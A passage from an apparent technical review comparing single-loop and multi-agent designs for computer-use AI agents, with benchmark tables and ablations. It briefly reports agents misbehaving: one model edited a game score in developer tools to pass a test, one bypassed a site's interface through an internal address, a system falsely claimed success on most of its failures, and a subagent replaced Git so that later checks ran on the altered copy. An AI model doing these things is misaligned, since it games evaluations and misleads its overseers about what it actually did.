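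Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.5 allow closer comparisons. The table adds two scores from outside the board. *Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports the score for Sonnet 4.6 in the authors' own framework, VLAA-GUI. The score for Opus 4.5 alone comes from Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*, a weaker source that collects scores published elsewhere.

| Model | System | Can run code | Score |
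|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Alone | No | 72.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | VLAA-GUI | Yes | 71.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Pointer Agent | Yes | 81.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Alone | Not stated | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Agent S3, one attempt (mean of five runs) | Yes | 66.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UiPath Screen Agent | No | 67.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Agent S3, best of ten attempts, with GPT-5 | Yes | 72.6% |
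| Claude Opus 4.5 | HIPPO Agent | Yes | 74.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | VLAA-GUI | Yes | 76.3% |

With the same main model, a framework can add anything from nothing to about ten points. Pointer Agent's gain with Sonnet 4.6 is too large to be ordinary variation between runs. It could come from the division of labour, code access, or better prompts and tools, but we can't separate these causes using the board's results. Code access alone doesn't guarantee a gain, since Agent S3 had it and scored no higher than Opus 4.5 by itself.

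Multiple attempts also confound comparisons. Agent S3's score rose from 66.0% to 72.6% when it made ten attempts at each task and selected one. Scores also depend on the step limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Even the same limit may not allow the same amount of work, because one step that runs a script can replace dozens of clicks.

A fair test of splitting would give the single loop the same code tool, step limit and number of attempts as the framework, and would run both several times. The board has no pair of entries that meets these conditions.

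### What each component adds in VLAA-GUI

Han and colleagues come closer to such a test by removing parts of their own system, VLAA-GUI. Its manager operates the screen and can call on separate helpers to write code, locate things on the screen, and search the web for instructions. A planner lists the conditions that must be visible when the task is complete, and a separate judge reviews the manager's claim to have finished. A loop breaker runs after every action and forces a change of method when the same action or screen keeps repeating.

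In one example, the task was to turn a presentation's slide numbers red. The manager changed one master slide, a template that controls other slides, and declared the task complete. The judge rejected the claim because the number was still grey. The search helper then found advice that a presentation can have several master slides, and the manager found and changed a second one. The judge rejected the next claim too, because the file wasn't saved.

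With Sonnet 4.6, the full system scored 71.67%, and a reduced version with only the manager, code writer and screen locator scored 69.19%. The difference of 2.48 points, or about nine tasks, is the best estimate of what the planner, judge, loop breaker and search add together, but it is small enough that a second run might change it noticeably. The reduced version is still split into components, so the comparison doesn't show how the full system differs from a single loop. Sonnet 4.6 alone scored 72.1%, but Han and colleagues point out that this isn't a proper control either, because that run used Anthropic's own screen tools and a method of cropping screenshots. The result still matters to builders, because the model with Anthropic's tools did as well as the whole framework.

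The results of removing one component at a time vary with the model and the step limit:

| Component removed | Sonnet 4.6, 50 steps | Sonnet 4.6, 100 steps | Gemini 3 Flash, 50 steps | Gemini 3 Flash, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.11% | 71.67% | 63.14% | 68.77% |
| Planner and judge | 68.53% | 68.81% | 66.00% | 67.34% |
| Loop breaker | 69.67% | 71.63% | 58.90% | 66.95% |
| Search | 68.92% | 70.04% | 62.54% | 65.82% |

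The loop breaker barely changed Sonnet 4.6's score at 100 steps, but it raised Gemini 3 Flash's by more than four points at 50. That makes sense, as Gemini 3 Flash got into loops about twice as often. The planner and judge lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score by nearly three points at 50 steps and raised it at 100. Perhaps the extra work they added used up too many of the 50 steps, though Han and colleagues don't test this.

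These differences should be interpreted with caution. Without the planner and judge, Sonnet 4.6 scored 68.81% at 100 steps, and the score was slightly higher when the loop breaker and search were removed too. Either the loop breaker and search do harm when nothing checks the result, or a difference of about a point is noise.

The effects were larger on WindowsAgentArena, a set of 154 Windows tasks. VLAA-GUI with Gemini 3 Flash scored 60.4% there at 50 steps, and removing any one of the three components lowered the score by 7.8 to 11.0 points. Han and colleagues also added all three to *CoAct-1*, the system with separate Programmer and GUI Operator components. Its score on 60 OSWorld tasks rose from 65.13% to 70.34%, a gain of about three tasks. The components seem to be useful on the whole, but a builder can't assume that a gain measured with one model will hold for another.

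### Current scores on OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0 leaves more room for a better design to show an improvement, but its scores are easy to misread. In August 2026, Simular announced a "73% success rate" for Sai, an agent that combines several frontier and specialist models (*Sai tops OSWorld 2.1, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs*, 2026). That figure is a partial score, so it can't be compared with the 20.6% binary success rate of the best single loop when the benchmark launched in June. Sai's binary success rate was 28.25%, less than eight points higher.

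Scores have risen since then, and the benchmark has changed too. According to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard*, the official table had not changed since 25 June as of early September. Later figures come from the companies themselves or from Snorkel AI, a research partner that runs its own leaderboard for the benchmark. Steel.dev keeps a table of reported scores and notes the conditions behind many of them.

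| System | Binary | Partial | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Launch paper, June 2026 |
| Simular's Sai | 28.25% | 73.0% | Simular's run, August 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 72.6% | OpenAI's run, offline tasks only |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.25% | 69.56% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic's run, with modified tasks and grading |
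| Simular's Sai | 41.7% | 77.3% | Simular's run on OSWorld 2.1, October 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.33% | 77.67% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard |

Neither Snorkel AI's leaderboard nor Steel.dev's table has a row for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra on this benchmark.

Scores depend heavily on which release of the benchmark is used. Snorkel AI's leaderboard has a second row for Claude Opus 5 at the same effort setting, with 31.43% binary and 68.31% partial success, and doesn't list the release for either row. Simular reports a partial score of 77.67% for Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.1, so the higher row is probably from that release. If so, the best like-for-like comparison has the two designs roughly tied. The decomposed system has 77.3% partial and 41.7% binary success, and the single loop has 77.67% and 44.33%. The binary gap is about three of the 108 tasks.

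The split may still save money. On the August release, Simular put Sai's cost at $15.70 per task and Opus 5's at $23.70, for similar partial scores. It attributes the difference to three things: Sai takes more actions per turn by writing code, it keeps its history short and reuses stored input, and it sends jobs such as locating buttons and checking results to specialist models. Only the third requires more than one model, so the figures don't show how much of the saving comes from the split. Replacing the model can reduce the time per task without a split. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra needed about 40 minutes per task in simulations of OSWorld 2.0, down from about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored higher.

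Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) argues that single loops have a weakness which better models won't fix. The company is a start-up building a separate model to control the screen. It points out that agents on OSWorld 2.0 often bypassed the interface. Asked to book a hotel suite, GPT-5.5 read the site's source code, found the internal address that accepts reservations and sent one there. Steelman Labs thinks large models do this because they can't operate an interface as quickly and precisely as a person. It wants a fast specialist model to handle the movements while a larger model plans. The company has a demonstration video but gives no benchmark score for this design.

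One of the benchmark's tasks, Chrome's dinosaur game, seems to suit such a specialist because it requires jumping over obstacles in real time. According to Simular, Sai measured the obstacles' speed from the pixels, wrote a program that monitored the screen and made the jumps, and passed in 23 turns. GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a single loop, took the same approach and passed in 46 turns. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the score directly in the browser's developer tools. The grading script accepted this at the time, but the current version gives it zero.

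## Splitting by role and by interface

The fast screen specialist that Steelman Labs proposes is a new version of an older design, in which one model decides what to click and another locates it on the screen. Builders have also split agents by interface, with one component writing code and another using the screen. Each design compensated for a weakness in the models of 2024 and 2025. Newer models do much of this work well, so builders have to ask whether the split is still worth the handoffs between components.

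### A planner and a grounding model

*GTA1* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical pairing of a planner with a grounding model. In its example, a user wants the italic words in a document enlarged from 12 to 14 points. At each step, the planner, a general model such as OpenAI's o3, receives the request, the steps so far and the current screenshot. It proposes several actions in words (eight by default), such as pressing Ctrl+H or clicking the "Format..." button in the Find and Replace dialog. A judge model, which can be the planner itself, picks one. The harness performs a key press directly, but for a click the grounding model first receives the planner's description and the screenshot and returns pixel coordinates.

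Earlier grounding models learned to predict the exact centre of a target, so training penalised a click near the edge of a button even though it would have worked. Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead, in which a model tries many answers and training favours those that earn a reward. For a predicted point (x, y) and a target that spans x_min to x_max and y_min to y_max, the reward is:

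r = 1 if x_min ≤ x ≤ x_max and y_min ≤ y ≤ y_max; otherwise r = 0

Rewarding the model for writing out its reasoning first lowered its accuracy from 50.1% to 46.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test with screenshots of professional software. This supports using a small model that only finds coordinates. But on live phone tasks, written reasoning raised success from 39% to 44% for a similar model that also received the goal and the history. The right place to click sometimes depends on context that a planner's one-sentence description leaves out.

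The *screen agent* from UiPath, a company that sells automation software, uses GPT-5 to plan and UI-TARS 1.5, a model trained to operate screens, to find the coordinates. As a safeguard, a third model detects the buttons, fields and icons in the screenshot. About 11% of the predicted points fell outside all of these elements. When this happens, the system crops a square of 512 by 512 pixels around the point and runs UI-TARS again on the crop. UiPath found that the second answer always differed from the first, but doesn't report how often it was right. Some clicks on empty space are also correct, for example to close a pop-up.

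Even with a specialist grounding model, grounding errors can make a run fail. In the extended version of their study, Abhyankar and colleagues examined GTA1 on 39 OSWorld tasks, with o3 as the planner. In 23% of the failures, the planner chose the right action, but the grounding model returned the wrong coordinates and the agent kept repeating the step. One run used all 100 of its steps trying to open a folder in a code editor, although the planner had correctly specified a click on the blue "Open" button. The split may make such loops more likely. The grounding model receives only the current description and screenshot, so it has no record of its earlier errors, and a planner that works in descriptions can only reword them.

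The 23% figure comes from a small sample. GTA1 with o3 fails a little under half of OSWorld tasks, so the 23% probably represents about four runs. A later audit by Dong and colleagues covered other agents and benchmarks and found a smaller share.

### How far newer models have taken over the role

A better planner helped these pairs more than a better grounding model did. Yang and colleagues tested two sizes of grounding model with two planners on OSWorld-Verified. Replacing the small grounding model with one more than four times its size raised the score by about 2 points (from 53.1% to 55.4% with o3). Replacing o3 with GPT-5 raised it by about 8 points (from 53.1% to 61.0% with the small grounding model). UiPath's system improved in a similar way. UiPath's *Technical Tuesday* describes the later version, which still separates the planner from a "targeter" that finds coordinates. The system's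 score on the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard rose from 53.6% with GPT-5 to 64.4% with Claude Opus 4.5, both with a 50-step limit, though UiPath may have changed other parts in the three months between the entries.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *CODA*, reached the same conclusion with scientific software. They paired a general planner with UI-TARS 1.5 and found that UI-TARS turned well-formed plans into accurate actions, but the planner often chose poor plans. They therefore trained only the planner, using reinforcement learning, and left UI-TARS fixed. Splitting the roles this way lets a builder adapt an agent to an unfamiliar program without retraining the part that clicks.

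When planners were first paired with grounding models, many general models could plan but couldn't click accurately. In Yutori's copy of the official leaderboard, o3 alone scored 23.0% in July 2025, and GTA1 with o3 scored 53.1%. Most of that 30-point gain probably came from giving o3 a way to click, since choosing among eight proposals instead of taking the first added only about two points on the original OSWorld (from 43.4% to 45.2%). Training the planner to click had nearly the same effect as adding a grounding model. A version of o3 that OpenAI had trained for computer use scored 42.9% by itself, although with twice as many steps.

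By December 2025 the gain had almost disappeared, and UiPath's system with Claude Opus 4.5 scored less than a point higher than the model alone. Eight newer single models have beaten that system using only screenshots. A separate grounding model can add little on ordinary desktop software for a builder who can use the strongest of these models.

A grounding model can still help a planner that clicks badly, such as MiniMax M3. Abhyankar and colleagues attribute less than 1% of GTA1's model costs to grounding and the rest to planning and judging. Adding a grounding model therefore costs little, but it saves money only if the builder can then use a cheaper planner.

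### A programmer and a screen operator

Improving an agent's clicking doesn't help much with tasks that a script would do faster, such as resizing a folder of images. *CoAct-1* assigned clicking and scripting to separate components under a manager.

The manager, o3, does not operate the computer itself. For each subtask, the Programmer has up to 20 rounds of scripting and the GUI Operator up to 25 screen actions. When the worker finishes, another model summarizes its history. The manager receives the summary and a new screenshot, and the system clears the worker's memory. Each worker therefore starts with a short history, but a Programmer that returns to a spreadsheet it edited earlier has only the information the manager passes on.

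The system scored 60.8% on OSWorld in August 2025, almost five points above the next-best system at the time. Single models have since scored more than 20 points higher, but its ablations (tests that remove one part at a time) are still informative. It scored 35.7% with only the Programmer and 50.7% with only the GUI Operator. On office tasks, it scored 40.9% with code alone, 43.5% with the screen alone and 64.8% with both, so each interface must have succeeded on some tasks where the other failed. Code alone scored lowest on browser, email and video-player tasks, at 16.2%.

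Much of the improvement came from the manager, though. The model behind the GUI Operator scored 31.4% by itself, with a limit of 100 steps. Putting o3 in charge of it, without the Programmer, raised the score to 50.7%, and adding the Programmer raised it to 60.8%. The stronger model in the manager's role therefore seems to account for about 19 points and code for about 10, although the step limits also differed. With the smaller o4-mini as both manager and Programmer, the score fell to 43.4%. Upgrading the Programmer from o4-mini to o3 didn't help (58.7%).

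This differs from what Kim and colleagues found in web research, where strong subagents under a weak manager did better than weak subagents under a strong manager. *CoAct-1* didn't test a strong Programmer under a weak manager, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. The manager in *CoAct-1* also chooses the interface, and a wrong choice wastes everything the worker does next. No ablation tested a single model with both the code tools and the screen, so the results show that two interfaces are better than one, but not that each needs its own agent.

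### StateAct's case for code first

*CoAct-1* treats the Programmer and the GUI Operator as equals. *StateAct*, a July 2026 paper from Salesforce researchers, uses code by default and the screen only as a last resort.

Its argument starts from what a screenshot leaves out. Suppose cell B7 of a spreadsheet shows a total of 1,240. The cell might contain the formula =SUM(B2:B6), or someone might have typed the number. Both look the same on screen, but only the formula will update when a figure above it changes. If s is the program state and f(s) is the screenshot it produces, then two different states can give the same picture:

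s₁ ≠ s₂, but f(s₁) = f(s₂)

No model can tell s₁ from s₂ using that picture, however well it reads images. A script can open the file and read the formula in B7. *StateAct* adds that success in most desktop tasks depends on the state they leave behind, such as a saved file or a changed setting. Small misreadings of the screen can also add up to a wrong result over hundreds of steps.

The argument is correct about a single screenshot, but an agent can take more than one. It can click on B7 and read the formula in the bar above the sheet, or scroll to rows that were out of view. *StateAct* acknowledges this but argues that code gets the same information directly, in fewer steps. However, the script that returns the formula doesn't return the displayed number or reveal that a chart covers half the table. *StateAct* expects no advantage from code on tasks such as image editing and page layout,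 where the user wants a visible result.

The system's main agent has a shell (a program that runs typed commands), Python, a file editor and a tool for viewing image files. It has no mouse or keyboard. To find where a program keeps its data, the agent uses what the model already knows about common applications, and it searches the disk when that isn't enough. It can call the GUI subagent only for a subgoal that is "irreducibly visual", which means one of two things:

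- The agent has searched and found no file, database or page structure that leads to the target.
- The effect exists only as an action on the screen, such as dragging a selection, closing a dialog that scripts can't reach or reading a value that appears nowhere else.

In one calendar task, the main agent used code to write the events into a calendar file and called the GUI subagent only to look at the result in the calendar program. The web subagent works mostly through the page's structure. Besides its finish gate, the system summarises old history when the context fills up and keeps a task list outside that history.

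In *StateAct*, calls to the GUI subagent made up only 1.1% of the main agent's steps on OSWorld 2.0 and occurred in 28 of the 108 tasks. But each call starts a separate loop, and when the turns in those loops are counted, screen work made up about 11% of all model turns. The main agent averaged 57 turns per task and the subagents together averaged 98, so most turns took place outside the main loop.

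### What StateAct gained

*StateAct* raised Claude Opus 4.8's binary success on OSWorld 2.0 from 20.6% in the benchmark's reference harness to 26.9%, a gain of about seven tasks. Partial success rose from 54.8% to 61.6%, and the cost per task fell from about $72 to $7.8. Claude Opus 5 has since scored higher in a single loop, so a newer model can improve results more than this change of harness did.

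*StateAct* took about 50% more turns than the reference (155 against 103), but each turn cost roughly a fourteenth as much. It generated less than half as much text, and its histories probably contained far fewer screenshots. A single loop that worked mainly through code might achieve much of the same saving.

The table shows how the system did when the researchers changed one or more parts, all with Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0.

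| Configuration | Binary | Partial |
|---|---|---|
| Reference harness, single loop | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Full *StateAct* | 26.9% | 61.6% |
| Shell only, with no screen, subagents or finish gate | 15.7% | 45.9% |
| Screen control given to the main agent, GUI subagent blocked | 18.5% | 51.3% |
| No task list or summarising of old history | 21.3% | 58.7% |
| Subagents allowed to delegate once more | Not given | 57.6% |
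| Main agent allowed to launch nested copies of itself | Not given | 57.9% |

The shell-only agent did worse than the reference, so code can't simply replace the screen. But the shell-only agent also lacked subagents and a finish gate, so the missing screen may explain only part of the drop.

Deeper delegation didn't help, but the experiment was a weak test of it because the agents used the extra level in only 7 of the 108 tasks. Those seven tasks would have had to lose about 60 points each to explain the four-point fall in the average. Much of the fall is more likely ordinary variation between runs, perhaps with some effect from the changed instructions. If so, two runs of nearly the same system can differ by several points, which makes the 6.8-point gain over the reference less certain. Such variation is less likely to explain the 10.3-point drop from giving the main agent the screen.

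Other comparisons gave mixed results. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, *StateAct* completed about three more tasks than the reference, and partial success hardly changed (42.0% against 41.5%). On OSWorld-Verified, where tasks are much shorter, *StateAct* scored 78.4% with Opus 4.8, against 77.3% for the reference. The researchers take this near-tie as a sign that working through code helps mainly on long tasks. That would fit their argument about accumulating errors, but OSWorld-Verified also leaves less room for improvement, and *StateAct* made large gains on three other benchmarks with fairly short tasks.

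The design also does worse on tasks that require asking the user a question. *StateAct* fully completed none of them, while GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 each completed 16.7% in the reference harness. The researchers explain that their harness never prompts the agent to ask. Across all 79 tasks that fell short of full marks, they found that the largest group, with 38, came from reasoning errors such as a wrong value or a misread instruction. Access to the program state doesn't prevent these errors, because an agent can read every cell correctly and still add up the wrong ones.

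### A weaker model at the screen

If the system needs the screen so rarely, a cheaper model might handle the screen work. *StateAct* replaced Opus 4.8 in the GUI subagent with SFR-CUA, an in-house model with 31 billion parameters, and kept Opus 4.8 as the main agent. The table gives average partial scores. AndroidWorld and MobileWorld are sets of phone tasks.

| Benchmark | Opus 4.8 alone | SFR-CUA alone | *StateAct* with Opus 4.8 at the screen | *StateAct* with SFR-CUA at the screen |
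|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 80.9% | 66.9% | 81.9% | 81.1% |
| WindowsAgentArena | 41.6% | 40.9% | 50.6% | 51.2% |
| AndroidWorld | 69.0% | 68.1% | 81.9% | 84.1% |
| MobileWorld | 51.3% | 48.7% | 70.1% | 68.4% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 54.8% | 7.6% | 61.6% | 43.2% |

The swap barely changed scores on four of the benchmarks, and *StateAct* concludes that a small model is good enough for occasional screen work on shorter tasks. But on three of the four, SFR-CUA alone was already within three points of Opus 4.8, so a large drop was unlikely. Only OSWorld-Verified tests the claim properly. There, SFR-CUA alone scored 14 points below Opus 4.8, but using it as the subagent lowered the whole system's score by less than a point.

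On OSWorld 2.0, switching to the weaker model lowered the score by 18.4 points and left the system below the shell-only agent. *StateAct* attributes the drop to the harder visual subgoals in these long tasks, but that explanation doesn't fit the numbers well. If the switch had affected only the 28 tasks that had used the GUI subagent, each would have had to lose 71 points on average, but the typical task scored only about 62 before the switch. The weaker model must have lowered scores on other tasks too. The main agent may have called it more often after failed attempts, or relied on false reports of success, but *StateAct* doesn't test either idea. For long tasks, a builder should measure the whole system after such a switch, because a component's share of the steps is a poor guide to how much harm it can do.

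### Whether one loop could do as well

*StateAct* attributes its gain to letting the agent observe program state, not to adding layers of agents. If so, a single loop with both code and the screen should do about as well as the divided system.

Their own ablation suggests otherwise. When they blocked the GUI subagent and gave the main agent control of the screen, partial success fell to 51.3%, below even the reference. The researchers treat this drop as evidence for working through program state. But the main agent apparently could still write code after the change. If so, it could observe as much as before, and the main difference was that a single history now held both the screen work and the code. The result then supports keeping the screen in a separate component at least as much as it supports using code.

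The drop has two plausible explanations, each with a different remedy. Screenshots may have crowded useful facts out of the main agent's context, in which case a subagent with its own history is a good solution. Or the agent may have clicked when it should have written code, just because clicking was available. In that case the split helps by restricting clicking, and better training or instructions might do the same inside one loop. *StateAct* doesn't report how often this version of the agent clicked, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

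The reference harness isn't a clean comparison either. *StateAct* describes it as the same model working from screenshots alone, but the earlier Opus 4.7, running as a single loop, already worked through code about as much as through the screen. If Opus 4.8 behaved similarly, the reference was a partly hybrid agent that could already use code, and *StateAct* changed how much it did so.

Two studies from September 2026 tested single loops with both interfaces. *CUA-Universe* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran several models on the same 244 OSWorld tasks, once with the screen only and once with a command-line tool as well. It also trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on 4,923 recorded runs in which another model had used both interfaces successfully. *HybridCUA* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trained two versions of the same small model in parallel, one with only the screen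 and one with both interfaces.

| Study | Model | Screen only | Screen and command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CUA-Universe* | GPT-5.5 | 66.8% | 68.0% |
| *CUA-Universe* | Seed2.1 Pro | 55.7% | 59.0% |
| *CUA-Universe* | Kimi K2.5 | 53.7% | 54.5% |
| *CUA-Universe* | Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 21.7% | 24.6% |
| *CUA-Universe* | Qwen3.5-9B, trained | 23.4% | 40.2% |
| *HybridCUA* | Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 38.8% | 18.4% |
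| *HybridCUA* | Qwen3.5-9B, trained on examples | 44.2% | 46.0% |
| *HybridCUA* | Qwen3.5-9B, with reinforcement learning too | 50.4% | 53.6% |

Access to a command line barely helped models that hadn't been trained to combine it with the screen. With it, GPT-5.5 completed three more of the 244 tasks. This result may understate the benefit, because Shi and colleagues left out tasks that involve system settings or span several applications, where code often helps most.

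The trained model in *CUA-Universe* gained 41 tasks from the command line, but this is weaker evidence for a single hybrid loop than it looks, because the model had learned from runs that used both interfaces and was at a disadvantage with only one. *HybridCUA* offers a fairer comparison, because its screen-only version was trained with comparable examples and the same practice tasks. There the command line added 3.2 points and cut the average number of steps from 22.1 to 14.0. Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from training, which alone raised the screen-only version from 38.8% to 50.4%.

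The same small untrained model gained about three points from the command line in one study and lost 20 in the other. The action format may explain part of the difference. *CUA-Universe* added a separate command-line tool, while Chen and colleagues had the model write every action, including clicks, as code inside a single shell command. An untrained model may have struggled with that format as much as with the choice of interface. After training on the same examples, the single format did better than separate tools (46.0% against 38.8%). A builder who splits a hybrid loop because it did worse in one trial may therefore be reacting to a detail of the harness.

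During reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues also rewarded the model for choosing a suitable interface. They first labelled each practice task by whether commands gave a clear advantage, based on 16 runs with the screen only, 16 with the command line only and 16 with both. They then gave a successful run a small bonus if its use of commands matched the label, and penalized commands that failed to run. Removing the bonus barely changed accuracy, but the model took more steps.

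After training, the model divided its work in a way similar to *StateAct*'s delegation rule. It used the command line for 84% of its steps on operating-system tasks and the screen for 74% of its steps in the Chrome browser. It checked results almost entirely through commands and used the screen for most work on position and layout. In one essay-formatting task, it closed a menu with the mouse and reopened the saved file in code to check the line spacing, all in one step. *CoAct-1* would have needed two workers and a handoff through the manager to do the same.

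So one model can learn when to click and when to write code, without a second agent to enforce the choice. Neither study shows that this is enough for long tasks, because both trained small models and tested them mostly on OSWorld, where histories are short and a subagent's fresh context matters less. A decisive test would run one strong model on OSWorld 2.0 with *StateAct*'s code tools, task list and finish gate, several times with the screen in the main loop and several times with it in a subagent. It would also need to record how often each version clicked.

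Until someone runs that test, a single loop with both interfaces is the easier option to try first, though a shell gives the agent much wider access to the machine than a mouse does. Simple guidance may also help. When Shi and colleagues kept the tools the same but told models which operations suited the command line and which suited the screen, the share of acceptable runs rose from 44% to 51% for Kimi K2.5 and from 45% to 54% for Seed2.1 Pro. The researchers could write those hints because they had built each task from known operations. Ordinary requests don't include such hints, but a builder could put *StateAct*'s two conditions for using the screen into a single agent's instructions.

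## Splitting into subtasks for subagents

In *StateAct*, the main agent waits while a subagent uses the screen. Koh and colleagues' system, MACU (multi-agent computer use), instead runs several subagents at once on separate virtual machines. This can save time when the work can be divided, and it keeps each subagent's history short, but the system has to copy what one subagent learns to any others that need it.

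### How the manager runs the graph

One OSWorld task is to look up five Hong Kong restaurants on Google Maps and enter their details in a spreadsheet. MACU's manager, a language model that cannot operate the desktop itself, builds a graph of subtasks from the request and a screenshot of the starting desktop. The five lookups are separate subtasks that don't depend on one another. A sixth subtask, filling in the spreadsheet, depends on all five. It leads to a final node, where the manager writes a summary for the user.

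The harness then works through the graph in a loop:

1. It starts the subtasks that are ready. With the limit of four at once, the fifth lookup waits for a free slot.
2. When a subagent stops, the manager reads its final response and latest screenshots. The manager can accept the result, ask for a summary or tell the subagent to continue.
3. The manager receives a list of the files that the subagent added or changed, and picks the ones to save.
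4. The manager either leaves the graph alone or revises it. It can add subtasks, rewrite or remove those that haven't started, and cancel one that is running.

The manager can make a fixed number of revisions, ten per task in the main experiments. Many are retries. In a trip-planning task, a subagent searched Booking.com for the Joseon Hotel in Seoul and found nothing, so the manager added a retry that listed other spellings, such as "Josun Palace". A retry can start from a copy of the machine as it was before the failed attempt and use a different method, such as keyboard shortcuts instead of menus. It can also continue from where the attempt stopped, which avoids repeating a login or refilling half a form.

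### What passes between machines

The subagent that fills in the spreadsheet has no record of the lookups, only its instruction, its own screen and any files the manager attached. Information can leave a finished subtask in four ways, and some of it can be lost in each.

| Handoff | What it carries | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Last screenshots | Usually the two latest views of the screen, for the manager only | Anything the subagent closed or scrolled past earlier |
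| Final report | The subagent's own account, in words | Details it left out or misread |
| Changed files | Files the manager chose to save | Unsaved edits, deletions and files the manager mistook for clutter |
| Inherited or cloned machine | The whole desktop, including open tabs, logins and half-filled forms | The live state of every other machine |

The first subagent usually has to include a restaurant's address in its report, and the manager then has to copy it into the next subagent's instruction. Both steps compress information, so the address could be lost at either one. Rewriting the instruction also uses up the revision budget, so a long chain of subtasks could exhaust the budget just by passing on results.

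*Beyond Sequential Interaction* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much complete instructions affect success. Its system, ParaGUI, has a planner and up to five workers on separate desktops with a shared folder. The planner writes every earlier result a worker needs into that worker's instruction. Replacing these instructions with simple orders to continue or finish lowered success on 51 tasks from 39.2% to 27.5%, a loss of six tasks.

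Written summaries can leave out information that a worker needs, though. Yu and colleagues also ran ParaGUI on OSWorld with Seed-1.8 as the only worker and compared it with Seed-1.8 alone. Adding the planner raised the overall score from 51.5% to 59.1% and the spreadsheet score from 51.1% to 78.7%. But it lowered the score on Chrome tasks from 63.0% to 45.7% and on GIMP, an image editor, from 80.8% to 65.4%. Yu and colleagues think that these tasks depend on what was on screen a moment ago, which a written summary can't convey. In one Chrome task, the worker received a 4,387-character history of the previous round and still failed. The researchers didn't test the obvious remedy of also passing on the earlier screenshots.

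A worker's report can also be wrong. In ParaGUI's main test, the system reported success in 111 of its 125 failures. Its planner receives no screenshots, so it had little besides the workers' reports to judge by.

A subtask that inherits a machine avoids these losses, but it can inherit only one. *Spine-Branch Coordination for Multi-agent Computer Use* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that virtualization software can copy a running machine but can't merge two. In its example, a user planning an Iceland camper-van trip wanted an interactive route map, five campground pages and three attraction pages left open. Separate MACU subagents had prepared these pages. The last subagent inherited the machine with the campground pages, so it had to rebuild the map from scratch.

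### Accounts and documents that several subagents change

Subagents on separate machines can still interfere with each other through the websites they log in to. Two subagents using one shopping account share a basket, and two that open the same online spreadsheet may both find row 14 empty and write there. A copy of a machine still connects to the same account, so if a subagent submits an order and then times out, a retry from an earlier copy may order the goods again. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* describes MACU as a research system that is not meant for live user accounts.

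Splitting a task among subagents can fail when they share a document. Ten of the tasks in ParaGUI involve finding information and writing it into one document. The system completed only one of them, no more than a single agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, and its longest chain of steps was 59, against 48 for the single agent. In some failures, the planner had divided a document in a way that led the workers to overwrite each other.

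Giving each subagent its own part to edit isn't always enough to keep subagents from interfering with each other. *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on software agents that share live systems, gives an example in which one agent reads a service's settings while another is still repairing them. Both carry out their tasks correctly, yet the service ends up in the wrong state. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) describes a similar problem with code, where agents edit different files that merge without a conflict but leave a reference to something that no longer exists. Shared tools are a risk too. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) reports that a coding subagent replaced the machine's copy of Git, the program that tracks versions of code, so later checks in the same run used the altered copy.

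Coding systems have some protection against this. The system in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) rejects an edit if the agent's view of the file is out of date, and the agent then rereads the file and tries again. A computer-use harness can't add such a check to someone else's website. It is safer to have one subagent make all the changes while the others only gather information, as in the restaurant task.

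### Separating the split from the stronger manager

In their main experiments, Koh and colleagues used Qwen3.6-27B, an openly downloadable model, for the single agent and for every subagent. They ran MACU once with Qwen3.6-27B as the manager and once with the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 as the manager. WebTailBench-v2 is a set of 609 web tasks, many spanning several sites.

| Benchmark | Single agent | MACU, Qwen manager | MACU, Opus 4.6 manager | Median minutes, in the same order |
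|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 43.8% | 44.9% (+1.1) | 48.5% (+4.7) | 27, 14, 21 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 52.2% | 52.4% (+0.2) | 55.6% (+3.4) | 19, 24, 34 |
| WebTailBench-v2 | 20.8% | 23.8% (+3.0) | 29.5% (+8.7) | 39, 61, 55 |
| Odysseys | 8.5% | 32.0% (+23.5) | 34.0% (+25.5) | 162, 116, 110 |

When Qwen fills both roles, no stronger model is involved, so any gain must come from the structure or the extra computation it uses. The gain was about four tasks on OSWorld and less than one on Online-Mind2Web, so most of the improvement on these two benchmarks came from Opus. On Odysseys, nearly all of the improvement remained without Opus.

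The graphs suggest why. Most OSWorld tasks have only one subgoal, according to Wang and colleagues, so there is little to divide. On Online-Mind2Web, the average graph started with 2.1 nodes, apparently including the manager's final summary, so nearly every task began with a single subagent. The graphs then doubled in size, mainly through retries. Opus seems to have helped with these by studying failed attempts and suggesting new ones, which doesn't require several subagents. Odysseys graphs started with six nodes, and many had independent parts.

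The comparison also gave MACU more resources. It could run up to four machines at once, with four times the memory and processors in total, while the single agent had one machine and a limit of 200 steps. Koh and colleagues partly address this by comparing success at the same total number of subagent actions. The single agent levelled off earlier, so more steps alone would probably not have closed the gap. But the action count excludes the manager's calls, which cost between $0.21 and $0.90 per task with Opus.

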